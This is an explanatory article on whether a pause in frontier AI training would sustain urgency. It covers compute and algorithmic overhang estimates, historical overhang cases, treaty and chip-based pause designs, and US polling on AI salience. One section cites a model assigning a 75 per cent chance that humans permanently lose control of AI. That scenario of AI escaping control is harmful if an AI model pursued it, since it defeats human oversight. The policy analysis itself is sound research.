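# Would an AI Pause Keep Its Own Urgency Alive? Overhang, Rivalry and Political Attention

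## What is the claim that a paused AI race would keep attention on itself?

An AI pause is a deliberate halt to training AI models more capable than those that already exist. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. Under most proposals, people could keep using existing models during a pause. The idea became widely known in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop such training for six months. Thousands of scientists and business leaders signed it. AI companies delayed some of their own work in 2026, but no government or treaty appears to have imposed a pause on training, so claims about how a long pause would unfold rest mostly on theory and on the history of other technologies.

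Supporters of a pause want time to research how to make AI systems do what their developers intend (alignment research), and to improve security, tests and ways for states to check on each other. This work could take years and would need sustained attention and funding. Attention to a technology often drops once governments have restrained it. There is an argument that AI would be an exception, because chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so the jump in capabilities when development resumed would get bigger every year, and because rival states would suspect each other of training in secret. On this view, a paused AI race would hold attention because it would never look safe to ignore.

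### Forms of pause

The word covers at least four arrangements, which differ mainly in what they leave running.

A single company can hold back its next model without a regulator or a treaty. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls this a frontrunner burning its lead, meaning that it uses some or all of its margin for extra precautions. The pause can last only until a competitor catches up, and Bostrom puts present leads at a few months. Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, explains the reasoning with a hypothetical case in which the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind. On this reasoning, the West should pause for just under two years. Alexander notes that nobody may know how close dangerous AI is or how long the lead is.

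A government can impose a moratorium on the developers in its territory. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, considers a US law against training runs above a threshold of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. (He discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.) The law would stop the largest US training runs but would not restrict chip factories, algorithm research or foreign developers. Bostrom worries that national moratoria may exempt national security work, which would push AI development towards the military.

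Several states can agree on a cap on training compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would limit how many floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps that chips perform) anyone may use in a training run. Chip registries, licences and restrictions inside the hardware would enforce the limit. Proposals of this kind often cite a figure such as 10²⁵ FLOP. A fixed figure soon goes out of date because better algorithms get the same capability from fewer operations, so the paper proposes that experts revise the cap regularly. They could adjust it when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best model needed. Bostrom sketches a more modest deal, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period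 and let inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres are idle.

The widest form of pause would also stop production of the chips most useful for training, along with research into more efficient algorithms. Karnofsky says he would choose this if everyone shared his view of the risks, and that the world might plausibly spend decades either paused or advancing in small steps with pauses between them. A reader replied under his post that a hardware halt of more than ten years would effectively dismantle Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and seriously damage TSMC, which manufactures them, and that the public would not accept it. That is one person's guess, but it points to a real difficulty. Al Ramiah and colleagues include a more limited measure, quotas on chip production.

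### Why attention might fade

The standard account of fading attention comes from the American economist Anthony Downs. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that public attention in the United States rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even when it is serious and unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they are later, when people do notice.
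2. In the stage of alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, some dramatic event wakes the public up. People are frightened and at the same time confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. Then they realise the cost of significant progress. A solution would take a lot of money and would require sacrifices from large groups, some of whom benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
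4. Intense interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, others suppress the thought or grow bored, and by this time another issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue lives on in a half-light, with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm almost always persist.

In his 1972 essay, Downs limits this cycle to problems that share three traits to some degree: most people do not suffer from the problem, the arrangements behind it greatly benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is. A paused AI race seems to fit. Its main danger lies in the future, so few people would suffer from it today. Chipmakers and the users of existing AI would benefit from continued progress in hardware. And a halt in training would give television nothing to film.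 A pause would add a difficulty that Downs did not discuss, since many people would see it as the solution and could easily stop paying attention to the problem.

The environment was Downs's own test case, and its later history supports him only in part. Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* reports that 4 per cent of US voters in 1984, 10 per cent in 1988 and 5 per cent in 1992 said the environment was the issue that mattered most to their vote. Over the same years, it became more potent in state and local politics, where people faced the hard choices directly. Downs himself thought that issues which had been through the cycle kept a higher average level of attention than issues the public had never discovered.

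A more important limit here is that his theory concerns domestic problems. It doesn't account for a foreign rival who may be gaining an advantage while the public is focused on other issues.

### The argument for an exception

Call a restrained technology dormant if its inputs are not improving much and nobody thinks a rival is pursuing it. A live one fails at least one of those tests. The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs), which the policy researcher David Manheim cited as a success in the debate that Alexander summarises, is close to the dormant end: no government expects a neighbour's secret refrigerant programme to upset the balance of power. Human cloning, another of Manheim's examples, is a more mixed case. Laboratory tools have kept improving, but states do not seem to believe that they are in a race to clone people. AI under a pause could fail both tests at once, and the case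 for an exception starts there. It runs in six steps:

1. The inputs to AI keep improving during the pause. Chips get better and more numerous, and algorithms get more efficient.
2. The overhang therefore grows. Overhang means the gain in capability that developers could obtain quickly if the pause ended, because compute or algorithms improved while it lasted.
3. People who are able to act notice that the overhang is growing.
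4. Rivals suspect each other of training in secret.
5. Attention to the paused technology therefore lasts.
6. Lasting attention produces preparation.

No published work seems to make the whole argument. The list is pieced together from claims that several writers made separately, usually for other purposes.

The steps about inputs and overhang are the most familiar. Alexander illustrates them with the six-month pause proposed in the open letter. Hardware would progress as usual during those months, and algorithmic research would slow only slightly because researchers would lack large models to experiment on. When the pause ended, every company would rush to use what had accumulated, and one big jump would replace six months of gradual progress. Bostrom adds an extreme version in which the pause holds until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern them. He also says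 that an international agreement might create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept the deal. Or suspicion might lead some countries to accuse others of cheating and set off a conflict.

These passages are all objections. Alexander uses the overhang to explain why hardly anyone in the debate would defend a simple six-month pause, and Bostrom's points come from a list of ways a pause could do harm. Neither says that the overhang or the suspicion would keep anyone alert. The argument for an exception treats two standard objections to a pause as a partial remedy for a third problem, the loss of attention.

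The hopeful part of the argument has less support. Karnofsky comes closest to making it. He thinks a US moratorium with broad public backing would probably be good even if it did nothing about chips or algorithms, because it would send a strong signal about how serious the threat is and how urgently the world needs protective measures. He says he has very low confidence in this. The signal he describes comes from passing the law, so it would be strongest on the first day, and his reasoning doesn't show that it would still be strong in the fifth year. He also warns that the end of a partial pause could bring extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race.

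Katja Grace offers a different mechanism in *AI pause* (2026), a short post in favour of pausing as soon as possible. She suggests that the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and that people would become more active if they saw their institutions stop it. She also suggests that a first pause would make a second one easier. Her mechanism relies on the first pause succeeding and doesn't involve the overhang. Several readers doubted her. One pointed to the Covid-19 restrictions, which in his impression left the public less willing to accept such measures again and gave their opponents years to organise. Another thought an early pause was about equally likely to make a later one more or less likely. Nobody in the exchange had data on the question. One of the risks Bostrom lists is that people will decide an early pause was pointless and refuse the next one.

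Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes pausing and whom Alexander quotes at length, supports the argument only in part. She predicts that political pressure to lift a pause will mount as countries outside it start to catch up. She too expects attention to last, but she expects it to go toward resuming frontier training, whereas in the argument's sixth step it goes toward preparation.

Only the opening of the argument rests on things researchers can measure today, namely how fast chips and algorithms improve, though a pause would change those rates to some extent. Whether the overhang grows is partly arithmetic and partly an empirical question about how quickly developers could turn better inputs into better models. The remaining steps are predictions about how people will behave. Past arms control and opinion surveys provide some evidence on whether officials notice slow technical change,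 whether rivals stay suspicious and whether either leads to useful work, but nobody has observed this under an AI pause. Awareness of the overhang and suspicion of rivals can substitute for each other, so if most people don't notice the overhang, fear of a secret programme might still hold their attention. The last step, from attention to useful work, has no similar backup, because people can watch a danger closely for years and do little about it, or do the wrong thing.

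How much of this applies depends on the form of pause. A company's delay may end within months, before attention has had time to fade, and its competitors are training in the open, so there is little to suspect. Foreign competition is also mostly visible under a national moratorium. Suspicion of secret work matters most under a treaty, because every party has promised to stop. Only a treaty that caps training compute while chips and algorithms improve fits all six steps. The widest halt, if it worked, would stop inputs from growing and so remove much of the overhang. This would make the pause safer in one respect, but it would also move AI towards the dormant end of the scale, where the issue is easier to forget.

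### Three things urgency can mean

Urgency here means the belief, among people able to act, that they must act soon. In discussions of a pause, the word often covers three things that can exist separately. They are public salience, or how prominent the issue is for ordinary people compared with other issues; attention among officials and experts; and willingness to spend money on the problem or accept delay because of it. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith's (2015) commentary on Downs's essay, *Anthony Downs, "Up and Down with Ecology"*, likewise separates the attention cycles of the public, the media and government, and distinguishes holding a belief from paying attention. For example, a voter may tell a pollster that advanced AI is dangerous but rarely think about it.

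Downs gives an example in which official attention survived while public salience faded and willingness to pay shrank. The US government created the Office of Economic Opportunity during the War on Poverty of the 1960s. By 1972 poverty was no longer a central public issue. The agency still existed, its staff still worked on the problem, and many of its programmes had achieved significant success, but its funding was far below what a decisive reduction in poverty would have required.

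A paused AI race could go the same way. An intelligence service might watch a rival's data centres for ten years while few voters knew about it and the legislature gave alignment research very little money. Suspicion would then have held the attention of a few hundred officials but not of the public, and preparation would still be underfunded. An official may also be willing to spend but not to wait. If she believes that the overhang is growing, she has a reason to fund safety work now, but also a reason to want the pause to end before the overhang gets larger.

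## What keeps improving during a pause, and how fast does an overhang grow?

The case for treating AI as an exception begins with its inputs. If they stopped improving when training stopped, a pause would create no overhang. The first of the four main inputs is the chip stock, the total computing power of the world's AI chips. The second is chip performance, which is how much computing power a buyer gets for a given sum. The third is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. The fourth is methods for improving a model that has already been trained. Developers can give it a further, shorter round of training (post-training) or let it use more compute on each answer during inference, the industry's term for running a finished model.

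Which of these continue depends on the form of pause.

| Input | One company pauses | One state imposes a moratorium | A treaty caps training compute | The widest halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | Grows | Grows | Grows, unless the treaty adds production quotas | Stops growing for the chips most useful in training |
| Chip performance | Improves | Improves | Improves | Slows sharply |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Improves, mostly at competitors | Improves, probably more slowly at home | Improves, but without large experiments | Slows, if states can police research |
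| Methods for existing models | Improve | Improve, unless the law covers them | Improve, unless the treaty covers them | Improve, unless the halt covers them |

A company that pauses alone mostly falls behind. Its competitors immediately use better chips and algorithms to build better models, so the company has to catch up when it resumes, but little overhang builds up worldwide.

A treaty with a fixed cap would let developers use some of the algorithmic gains during the pause. Regularly revising the cap, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, would hold capabilities steadier, but those gains would then build up until the pause ended.

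Rules on training may not cover methods for improving existing models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restrictions on training, on inference and on post-training as separate powers that authorities may need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that using more compute when a model runs can improve its outputs. There seems to be no published estimate of how much these methods add each year. Developers could use them immediately, so existing models would improve during the pause. Only the gains that the rules held back would add to the overhang.

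### Growth rates for chips and algorithms

Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew at roughly six times a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

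These figures cover sales, not the total stock. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises, at second hand, an earlier Epoch AI estimate that total capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By January 2026 the stock exceeded 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a common unit.

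The stock of AI chips would keep growing even if sales stopped rising. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock because growth has been so fast. If sales have grown 2.5 times a year for some time and owners retire few chips, the stock equals about 13 months of sales at today's level. Two more years at that level would nearly triple it.

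Chip performance improves more slowly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the gain in compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year over six decades, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of about 1.3 times. Most of the growth in the chip stock therefore comes from spending, which *From AGI to ASI* says has risen roughly 2.5 times a year for the last decade. Epoch AI measures computing power rather than the number of chips, so multiplying its figures by a separate rate for chip performance would count the same gain twice.

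Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability* reviews a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That equals a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). *From AGI to ASI* uses a figure of three times a year and cites another estimate of about six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks more directly, by looking for models that match earlier ones with less compute. It finds yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of around 10, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

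Scale may explain part of the disagreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. For small training runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, it finds that the gain over a decade could be only 20 times, or about 1.35 times a year, which is less than hardware contributed. At the scale of 2023 models, 72 per cent of the gain, measured logarithmically, came from switching from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a later correction to the balance between model size and training data.

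It is harder to predict how much algorithms would improve during a pause because the yearly averages smooth over a few big jumps, and a two-year pause might contain one such jump or none. Researchers who could run only small experiments might also struggle to tell which ideas would work in large training runs.

### The arithmetic of an overhang

Effective compute combines the two trends. It is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If O(t) is the factor by which effective compute has grown after t years of pause, then

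O(t) = 2^(t/d) × a^t

where d is the time in years that compute takes to double and a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a pause lasts two years, compute doubles every six months (d = 0.5) and algorithms become three times as efficient each year (a = 3). Compute grows by a factor of 16 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 9, so developers would end the pause with 16 × 9 = 144 times the effective compute they had at the start. That is growth of 12 times a year, close to the rate in *From AGI to ASI*, which multiplies the gains from better chips, more spending and better algorithms to get about 11 times a year and rounds this down to 10.

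Suppose compute doubles only every two years (d = 2) and algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year. Over two years, compute contributes a factor of 2 and algorithms 2.25, for a total of 4.5. For the stock to grow this slowly, chipmakers would have to sell only a little over half as much computing power each year as they do now. The algorithmic rate is below the bottom of the interval for large models, though above the rate for small training runs.

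Recent measurements lie between these cases. With Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time and the central estimate of 2.7 times a year for algorithms, effective compute would grow about 46-fold in two years. Uncertainty about algorithms alone gives a range of about 20-fold to 250-fold.

The formula assumes constant growth, so it is more useful for short pauses than for long ones. Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for another decade. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

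### Would a developer catch up?

Effective compute measures what developers could put into a training run, rather than the capability they would get out. On many tests, each tenfold increase in compute tends to improve results by a roughly similar amount. By that measure, the fast case is just over two tenfold steps and the slow case is about two-thirds of one. The fast overhang has 32 times as much effective compute as the slow one, but would be only about three times as large in capability.

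Developers would also need time to use it. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. After a pause, many of the world's chips would be in use serving customers, and developers would have to buy them or move them to training. They would also need enough suitable data.

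The size of an overhang also depends on whether a developer could make good use of so much compute at once. Zach Stein-Perlman sets out two simplified views in *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. On the first view, progress follows an underlying curve, and a developer that resumes quickly reaches the point where it would have been without the pause. On the second, the developer resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves it two years behind permanently. Only the first view gives a full overhang. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

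Stein-Perlman imagines a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If it had been nearly as good as GPT-4, capability would seem to come mostly from compute, and developers with enough chips could leap ahead. If it had been much worse, developers would seem to depend on techniques that take years to accumulate. During a pause they could develop some of those techniques on small models, but they would miss whatever they normally learn from one large training run before starting the next. He argues that a run with 10²⁸ operations should go better if the developer did one with 10²⁷ a year earlier.

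AI progress also leads to further progress, because better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. A pause would interrupt some of this, which makes a full catch-up less likely, but companies could still sell access to their existing models and use them for research.

Current trends give another reason to doubt a full catch-up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, while the computing power of new chips has grown about 2.5-fold. Over two years, those rates would multiply training compute by about 25 and the computing power of new chips by roughly six. To return to the old trend, leading developers would need a much bigger share of the world's chips than they had before the pause. They could still make a large jump in training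 compute without fully catching up.

Whether the jump happens also depends on how the pause ends. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman points out that an overhang does no harm if the restriction holds and nobody can evade it. An overhang becomes dangerous when a restriction ends suddenly, for instance because the law expires, a court strikes it down or a government alarmed by foreign progress repeals it. He recommends that governments plan for what comes after a cap. They could raise it gradually or replace it with safety tests of large training runs.

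A reader of the post raised a different concern, that much of the overhang is in running models rather than training them. The reader estimated that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips for training but could run on about eight. A larger chip stock at the end of a pause would therefore let a developer run far more copies of any new model, even if the model were only slightly better.

### Has any other technology had an overhang?

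If overhangs were common, there should be past cases where progress in a technology stopped for an outside reason, the inputs kept improving, and progress then jumped when work resumed. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts, examines several hundred graphs for such cases. The graphs came from a database of 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and output over time, and from a set of 21 case studies of sudden technological progress. The search was for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back towards the trend, with a check on what had caused each pause. It also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

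The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In a separate case study, AI Impacts calculated that once drivers put these engines in cars, the record rose at 164 miles per hour a year, compared with 1.8 just before. But the record never quite got back to the old trend, and after two years it stalled again. Setting speed records was also a hobby with little money behind it. If fast cars had mattered to states or large companies, someone might have fitted a jet engine years earlier.

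Optical cables and particle accelerators also had rapid growth after pauses, but technical obstacles caused those pauses, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a legal halt. Alcohol Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, might have produced an overhang because general industrial methods improved during the ban. But there was no good data on production costs, and consumption was lower after the ban than before it.

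The author concluded that overhangs are at least uncommon and gave three possible reasons. Governments rarely lift a restriction completely, even one they introduced as temporary. A ban makes investors and students lose interest in a field, and they may not return quickly. And if the restricted technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs will improve more slowly.

Readers later proposed the interwar navies as an example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, while aircraft kept improving. After the treaty system lapsed in 1936, and especially after Pearl Harbor, the United States built ships very quickly. One reader calculated that the tonnage of its navy rose nearly sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The post's author checked tonnage figures for several countries and found what looked like an overhang in the US navy, and perhaps the Italian one,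 but in no other great power's. A naval historian then persuaded the author that the figures were unreliable and that some were off by a factor of ten. It was also doubtful that the treaty explained the American buildup, since a country at war with Japan would have built many ships anyway. The author kept the original conclusion.

This evidence should lower confidence in a large AI overhang, but a reader commenting on AI Impacts' post pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Many technologies advance only through research on the technology itself, so a pause leaves little to catch up on. AI may instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. In the land speed record, the closest case to a real overhang, the missing input came from another industry that hadn't paused.

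### Would a pause cut demand for chips?

AI is one of the main markets for the chips it depends on. If a pause reduced demand, chipmakers would earn and invest less, and the overhang would grow more slowly. Research on algorithms might also slow, because fewer companies would pay for it.

The usual reply is that people would still want to use existing models. In September 2026, shares in Nvidia fell 3 per cent, AMD 4 per cent and Intel 6 per cent after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. But analysts told the Los Angeles Times that customers could keep using current models during a pause (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no material slowdown in growth.

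Some proposals would push chips towards inference. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, begins with a temporary pause in which the government could require companies to use all their compute for inference. Epoch AI argues that most AI compute probably sits outside the leading developers, so a halt to their training would remove only part of the demand. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that American AI companies can't get enough chips. If some buyers cut their orders, others would probably take the chips.

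The reply is more convincing for the first year or two of a pause than for the fifth. Companies buy chips partly because they expect better models to attract more customers. If a pause lasted, some would stop expecting this, and ambitious researchers might choose another field. But demand would have to fall a long way to prevent an overhang. Even if chip sales stayed flat and algorithms became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, developers would have more than six times as much effective compute after two years.

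### When catching up lowers the risk

The economist Li Gan (2026) shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that whether rapid catch-up after a pause would be dangerous, as people usually assume, depends on where the danger comes from and when the pause takes place.

Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. He takes these numbers from the AI Futures Project and describes them as judgments, not estimates.

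He divides the danger into two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a certain capability in the world, and it builds up with time. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable model, and it builds up with each gain in capability. Leaving safety research aside, the total hazard is

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where F is the level of capability, h(F) the state hazard at that level, t′(F) the time a developer spends per unit of capability, and k(F) the step hazard. Speed appears only in the first term. A developer that moves faster spends less time with each dangerous model and takes the same total risk from the steps between them.

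Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the rules are. He also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so at a given level of capability it doubles every year. Suppose the developer pauses for a year at the very start. Then a milestone that would have arrived in month m arrives in month n, where

2^(n/12) = 2^(m/12) + 1

The next milestone after the pause comes 12 months late. The final one comes about five months late, around month 23 instead of month 18, so by then the developer has made up about seven of the 12 months. This partial catch-up falls between the two views in *Cruxes for overhang*.

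In this example the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. The early model is fairly harmless, so waiting adds little danger, and the developer then passes through the most dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. If the pause comes later, the world spends the extra year with a more dangerous model. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because waiting adds more danger than the faster catch-up removes.

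This result depends on the assumption that a developer moving twice as fast takes on twice the step hazard per month, so that the total stays the same. People who worry about an overhang tend to believe that rushing makes each step more dangerous, because developers have less time to test one model before they train the next. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if step hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, and he notes that Bostrom lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. Nobody has measured how step hazard varies with speed. The benefit in Gan's scenario is also small compared with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, so a moderate increase in risk from rushing might cancel it.

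Gan's model offers a better reason to welcome extra compute. In the model, compute quadruples during a year's pause, so a developer could then follow its original path a year late with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research. In one version, the developer moves its research compute to safety work during a year-long pause at the start, then keeps to the original pace, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent. That result depends on a guess about how productive safety research is, and someone would have to stop the developer from using the spare compute to go faster.

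### Two designs that would limit the overhang

The overhang formula has one factor for chips and one for algorithms. Two recent proposals each concentrate on a different one.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts both AI training and research. The institute is a non-profit that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would prevent retraining some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would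 have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors could check that operators were running existing models and not training new ones.

The proposal would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, because better algorithms would still make models under the limit more capable. Interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help enforce the ban. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a similar regime, which permits inference but restricts research on general AI capabilities and on ways to spread training across many sites.

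If the research ban worked perfectly, a would fall to 1 and only chips would add to the overhang. At the recent rate reported by Epoch AI, new chips would still increase compute about sixfold in two years. The draft requires new chips to be tracked but lets companies keep making them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that the growing stock would also let a secret project that broke the treaty reach the frozen frontier sooner. The research ban would be harder to check than a ban on large data centres, because a few people with a modest number of chips can work on an algorithm.

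More than two dozen researchers published the second proposal, the "hardwired pause", in October 2026. States would halt production of chips that can train frontier models, and manufacturers would instead make chips that run approved models but are impractical for training. As production of these inference-only chips grew, states would phase out the older chips. In an op-ed for Mint, Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue that such a pause could last a decade or more because the supply chain is so narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss.

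The proposal also changes the argument about demand. Some manufacturers already make chips with a particular model built in, but few customers want them because developers replace their models so often. These chips would become more attractive during a pause, so spending on chips could stay high without adding to the stock of chips that developers could use for training.

The older chips would remain for the first few years, so the plan needs a thorough census of them and a way to verify that nobody is training on them. After the phase-out, anyone who wanted to resume would first have to rebuild the chip supply, and the chip factor in the formula would be below its starting value. Algorithms would still improve, and the op-ed acknowledges that this could limit how long the pause lasts and make cheating easier to hide.

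If algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year, the compute needed to match a given model would fall about 58-fold in ten years, and a project on the scale of Astra's 100,000 chips would need fewer than 2,000. If they became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed would fall about 59,000-fold, and in principle two chips would be enough. Progress that fast seems unlikely without large experiments, but even at the slower rate, inspectors would have to look for much smaller projects. The obvious remedy is to restrict algorithm research as well, which would bring the treaty close to the widest form of pause.

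## Would the public and officials notice an overhang they cannot see?

Better algorithms would make a pause harder to police, and most people would never hear about them. An overhang is unused potential, so it gives people no new product to try and no accident to report. It can create urgency only if someone infers it from other signs and then convinces people who can act.

### Where the signs would appear

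Chip sales are the easiest sign to follow. Manufacturers report their revenue every quarter, and investors, analysts and export control officials read the figures closely. Sales could mostly still be followed under a treaty that didn't restrict chip production, and the registries that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would give governments a better count of chips. But sales figures don't show what a developer could train with the chips. An investor who sees Nvidia's chip sales rise may conclude that existing models are popular.

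Data centres are easier for everyone else to see, and many people don't want one nearby. According to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 61 per cent of registered US voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres in their area, and 8 per cent like them. These figures don't show why, but few objectors are likely to be thinking about how much training the buildings would make possible after a pause. From the road, a data centre that runs existing models looks the same as one that could train new models. Under the hardwired pause, new data centres would even make the overhang seem to be growing when it wasn't, because their inference-only chips would add nothing to the stock of chips for training.

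Published efficiency gains come closest to a direct measurement of the algorithmic half of the overhang, but mostly other researchers read about them, and their estimates of the gains already differ widely. A pause would make these estimates less reliable, because researchers couldn't check them against large training runs and companies might publish less. A ban on research, as in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would stop much of the legal research and drive the rest into secrecy.

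Officials would therefore depend heavily on experts to know what was happening. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. He said that when his institute presented its own research alongside work by independent groups, governments took the package more seriously than they would have taken the independent work alone. A pause that kept such institutes funded would preserve this channel, but the experts would have a harder case to make because they would have to point to a trend instead of a new model.

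The last sign is better use of the models that already exist. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 53 per cent of American voters use an AI tool at least once a week, so the audience for these improvements is very large. A pause wouldn't weaken this sign and might strengthen it, since companies that couldn't train new models would put more effort into products. But better products show people what current models can do, and people could easily mistake that for all of AI progress.

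Most people would still see data centres and products, which reveal little about an overhang. The more informative evidence would reach a few thousand specialists, and some of it would get less reliable every year.

### How much attention AI gets

No single poll seems to have asked the same question about the importance of AI throughout 2023–2026. For 2026, Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) gives monthly results from asking American adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem. Gallup has no separate category for AI, and the nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", got 1 per cent in September and no more than that in any month from January. Over the same period, between 25 and 38 per cent of people named an economic problem. Some of those who worry about AI may have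 said "jobs" instead, but unemployment got only 1 to 3 per cent. The survey's margin of error is about four percentage points, so it can't detect small changes in such a rare answer.

Other pollsters mention AI in their questions. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters which of 16 issues was the biggest facing the country. Shortly before the November 2026 elections, National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reported an AP-NORC poll that asked what the next Congress should treat as a high priority. Pew asked how important each of 16 issues was to people's vote, and Harbath reports answers to a question about AI alone.

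| What people had to do | Result for AI | Leading issue in the same poll |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important problem without a list (Gallup, September) | 1% for computers and technology | Government and poor leadership, 30% |
| Pick the biggest issue from a list of 16 (Echelon Insights, June) | 1%, or 4% including second choices | Cost of living, 29%, or 46% including second choices |
| Say what Congress should make a high priority (National Herald) | About 40% for new AI laws | Living costs, about 80% |
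| Say whether each issue is very important to their vote (Pew Research Center) | 44%, 11th of 16 | The economy, 84% |
| Say whether presidential candidates in 2028 should have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection (Harbath) | 81% essential or important | None |

The result ranges from 1 to 81 per cent, depending on how much the question reminds people of AI and whether it makes them choose. The open question is the best measure of salience because it records what people think of without help. The prompted questions are closer to measuring belief. They show how voters might respond if a politician raised the issue, which matters for passing a law on AI. The open question is more relevant to keeping a legislature interested in a pause year after year, and very few people mention AI when answering it.

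AI's importance to the public shows some sign of growing from this low base. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues early in the year but found that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous twelve months.

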